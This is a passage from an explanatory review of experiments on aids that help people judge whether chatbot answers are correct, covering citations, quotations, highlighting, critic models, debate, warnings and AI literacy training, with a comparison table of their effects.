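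Unopened links can become a surface cue. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that links made an answer seem more credible just by being there. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions, then attached no citations, one or five to its answers. Some participants got random citations taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. They trusted answers with relevant citations more than answers with random ones. They checked citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them. The study didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how many errors people missed as a result.

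A quotation saves the reader from opening a page and searching it. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear on the page, but not that the page is reliable. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested verified quotations at Google DeepMind. People recruited online researched whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Some worked unaided, and others also saw parts of an AI fact-checker's output, such as its search results, selected quotations or verdict.

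The main results cover 280 sentences that the AI fact-checker was unsure about. Its verdicts were right for only 60.5% of them. Search results with quotations raised people's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, while search results alone had no clear effect. People shown the quotations didn't see the fact-checker's verdict. The quotations helped most where that verdict was right (79.3% accuracy, compared with 71.3% unaided), and they didn't reduce accuracy where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). These figures split the sentences by whether the fact-checker was right, so they don't show what share of Gemini's errors people caught.

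### Highlighting

Highlighting can direct readers to the parts of an answer that matter for checking it. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which the model highlights facts in the question and the parts of its answer that rely on them. In the study, 63 students judged answers to maths and reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Some saw the highlights, and others saw answers with the highlights removed.

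Students with highlights wrongly rejected 15.5% of right answers, compared with 21.2% without them. But they caught only 54.8% of wrong answers, compared with 72.2%. The model also adds highlights to its wrong answers, which seems to have made those answers look well supported.

The paper points out that models are usually right, so highlights could still increase the share of correct verdicts. By its figures, they would do so when more than about 75% of a model's answers are right. If 90 out of 100 answers are right, readers with highlights would wrongly reject 14 of them instead of 19, but accept 4.5 of the 10 wrong answers instead of 2.8. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

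Highlighting can instead mark the words a model was unsure about. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in pictures. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. In one version, red marked words the model had given a probability below about 37%, and pink marked other words below about 61%.

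On the logic questions, when the advice differed from their own answer, people resisted wrong advice 62% of the time with highlighting and 44% without. They also rejected right advice more often with highlighting (48% versus 34%), though that difference could be due to chance. In the estimation task, highlighting made people less willing to adopt even good advice in full. A low-probability word isn't necessarily wrong, because the model may simply have had several ways to phrase the same fact.

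*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty in each part of an answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked any text that isn't highlighted. Methods that compare a model's repeated answers for consistency also fail to highlight a false claim if the model makes it every time.

### Showing disagreement

If a model gives different answers to the same question, showing them side by side can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. A contradiction within one answer is a similar clue. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

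Participants rejected 30.3% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, which appeared in only three questions, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

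People may be swayed more by agreement among an AI's recommendations than by disagreement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice from an AI that combined different kinds of data. Showing people the separate recommendations behind the advice made them follow it more often when the recommendations agreed. It made no difference when the recommendations disagreed, even though disagreement seemed to be a useful sign of errors.

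Agreement between answers could therefore become a surface cue too. Five answers from the same chatbot can all repeat one mistake, yet readers may treat them as independent confirmation. A display of several answers would help more if it also showed how often matching answers are wrong.

### Critiques by a second model

A second model can point out mistakes that the reader would have missed. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is an early example. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone.

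The AI fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study shows why a critique can fail to improve people's judgement. When people saw its reasoning and verdict as well as its quotations, their accuracy rose to 86% where the verdict was right. Where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working unaided. These effects largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy didn't clearly improve.

Adding the fact-checker's confidence didn't prevent this, although that confidence was fairly well calibrated and never exceeded about 62% for these sentences. So a clear critique, like a clear answer, may persuade readers whether or not it is correct.

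Experts also miss many mistakes by AI judges. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts who checked its output caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. They often recognized a problem without changing their own rating of the video.

A critic should also be independent of the model it checks. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of people making charts with chatbots, warns that a model evaluating its own output may repeat the reasoning that caused the error. It recommends adding a second view from a separate source, such as totals calculated directly from the data and shown next to the chart.

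A developer can also divide the work between people and the critic, without showing people a critique. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and used the majority verdict of several people for the other 280 sentences. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the combination. It rose to 91.3% when people had the quotations, though some of that increase may come from practice, because the people with quotations took part later and some had already done the task.

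### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a false claim would be hard to defend against an opponent who can expose its weaknesses. Early experiments gave mixed results. In Jain and colleagues' summary, debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

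*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after hearing from the AI. In some sessions, two GPT-4o debaters argued opposite sides for three rounds. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time. The models had reference sources in both cases, and participants could ask questions.

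Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser mostly made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. In the published counts, people initially disagreed with 61% of the wrong positions it would go on to defend and 38% of the right ones. After hearing it, they disagreed with 37% of the wrong positions and 16% of the right ones.

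Among people with mainstream views, debate and the single adviser corrected about the same share of initial mistakes (43% and 42%), but the adviser led people to abandon 36% of their right answers, compared with 13% for debate. Debate's advantage was much smaller among sceptical people and could be due to chance.

The experiment had no group that spent the same time reading the sources without an AI, so it can't show how much the arguing itself helped. Debate also has to start with the right pair of answers. Choosing them is easy for a true-or-false claim, but someone who asks a chatbot for a date doesn't know which other date to consider.

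Jain and colleagues found no benefit from debate. Participants who saw two opposing fact-checks of the same sentence did about as well as people working unaided, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. The researchers suggest people may have ignored the debate. The debate had only one round and no chance to ask questions, which may explain the different result.

### Warnings and lessons

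A general warning is very easy to add, but it doesn't show readers which answers are wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, one version of the advice always ended with the same reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder resisted 56% of wrong advice, compared with 44% for people who didn't, and rejected 29% of right advice, compared with 34%. The gap between how often people followed right advice and wrong advice was significantly larger with the reminder, though neither change was conclusive by itself.

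The reminder did not produce the same improvement in the estimation task. The paper also warns that people may learn to ignore a message that appears with every answer.

Another version left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. They resisted wrong advice more often (63%), but they may also have rejected more right advice (42%). In the estimation task, this version made people less likely to move towards good advice at all.

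Teaching people about AI can have a similar drawback. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, while the others read only a general introduction.

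Students who read the full text accepted 48.7% of wrong suggestions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of right suggestions, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. The text seems to have made them more suspicious of suggestions in general, but no better at telling wrong ones from right ones.

Likewise, students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more right ones. Puppart and Aru note that short texts reduced reliance on wrong advice in some earlier experiments with other AI systems, so the result may depend on the text, the task or the small sample.

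Another attempt had a better result. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task, though this skill is broader than spotting wrong answers.

### Practice and cognitive feedback

People can also improve with practice. In Jain and colleagues' study, the accuracy of people working unaided rose from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences between the first and third rounds. The researchers drew both groups from the same pool, but the groups weren't identical, so some of the gain may reflect which people returned.

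This improvement changed which aids were useful. In the third round, quotations no longer raised accuracy on the sentences the AI was unsure about, and showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered it. An aid that helps beginners may therefore need to be changed or removed as they learn.

Lens-model researchers have tried to speed up this kind of learning with cognitive feedback. After someone has judged a series of cases, the researchers show them how strongly each cue was associated with the truth and how much weight they gave it. With ordinary outcome feedback, people learn only whether each judgement was right. This is a slow way to learn about imperfect cues, because one right or wrong answer doesn't reliably show whether the person used a good rule.

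In a 1989 review, William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor concluded that cognitive feedback can improve judgement, mainly because people learn how the cues relate to the truth. Learning how much weight they themselves gave each cue added little.

Cognitive feedback on a chatbot's answers might show a reader that length correlates at 0.6 with their trust in an answer but only 0.1 with its correctness. None of the experiments described here gave people this kind of information about a model's answers. The closest was the trivia game with an imaginary AI agent, in which players got outcome feedback after each round.

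Cognitive feedback can improve G and R_s in the lens model equation, which depend on the reader, but it can't improve R_e, which depends on the answers. Suppose G is 0.7, R_s is 0.8 and readers have no outside knowledge. If R_e is 0.5, perfect feedback could raise achievement from 0.28 to 0.5. If training has reduced R_e to 0.2, perfect feedback could raise achievement only from 0.11 to 0.2.

Readers would also need new feedback when the model changes. Unkelbach's experiments suggest that people can learn to reverse their interpretation of a cue, but what they learn from one chatbot could mislead them when they switch to another. Long reasoning, for example, is a sign of error in some models and not in others.

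### Time and expertise

The next table compares the aids by sensitivity and time. The figure to the left of each arrow is without the aid, and the figure to the right is with it. The sensitivities are approximations calculated from the published rates. A negative sensitivity means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. For the single adviser and debate, the left-hand figure is from before people heard the AI. The debate figures assume people judged true and false claims equally well.

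| Aid | Sensitivity (d′) | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Links, no explanation | −0.3 → 0.2 | 58 → 79 seconds |
| Links, with explanation | −0.2 → 0.1 | 64 → 82 seconds |
| Supporting facts highlighted | 1.4 → 1.1 | 62 → 47 seconds |
| Uncertain words highlighted (logic questions) | 0.3 → 0.4 | longer |
| Fixed reminder (logic questions) | 0.3 → 0.7 | little change |
| Text about ChatGPT | 0.7 → 0.4 | 98 → 94 seconds, after about 4 minutes of reading |
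| Single adviser | 0.6 → 0.7 | about 11 minutes |
| Debate | 0.7 → 1.1 | about 11 minutes |

The tasks differed too much to rank the aids by their final scores, and some of the changes could be due to chance. Debate takes far too long for everyday questions, though it might be worth the time for an important decision. Links added about 20 seconds on average, mostly because a minority of people opened them and spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1.

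Outside experiments, people may spend even less time than that. In *Vibe Visualizing*, participants tried to verify the data only three times in 60 sessions. An aid that works only when the reader makes an effort may therefore help less in practice than in an experiment.

Links and quotations are the most promising aids for people who lack expertise. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people couldn't answer, and links still helped. If a quotation gives the year the Suez Canal opened, a reader can see that the chatbot gave a different year without knowing any history. Highlighting an uncertain word only shows the reader where to look, and judging a critique may take as much knowledge as judging the original answer.

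Experts may trust their own judgement too much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When both groups saw only the AI's suggestion, tutors were wrong on 20.6% of the questions the AI had got right, compared with 13.4% for the online workers. When the AI also explained its reasoning in words, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Highlighting had no clear effect on how often people were wrong when the AI was right.
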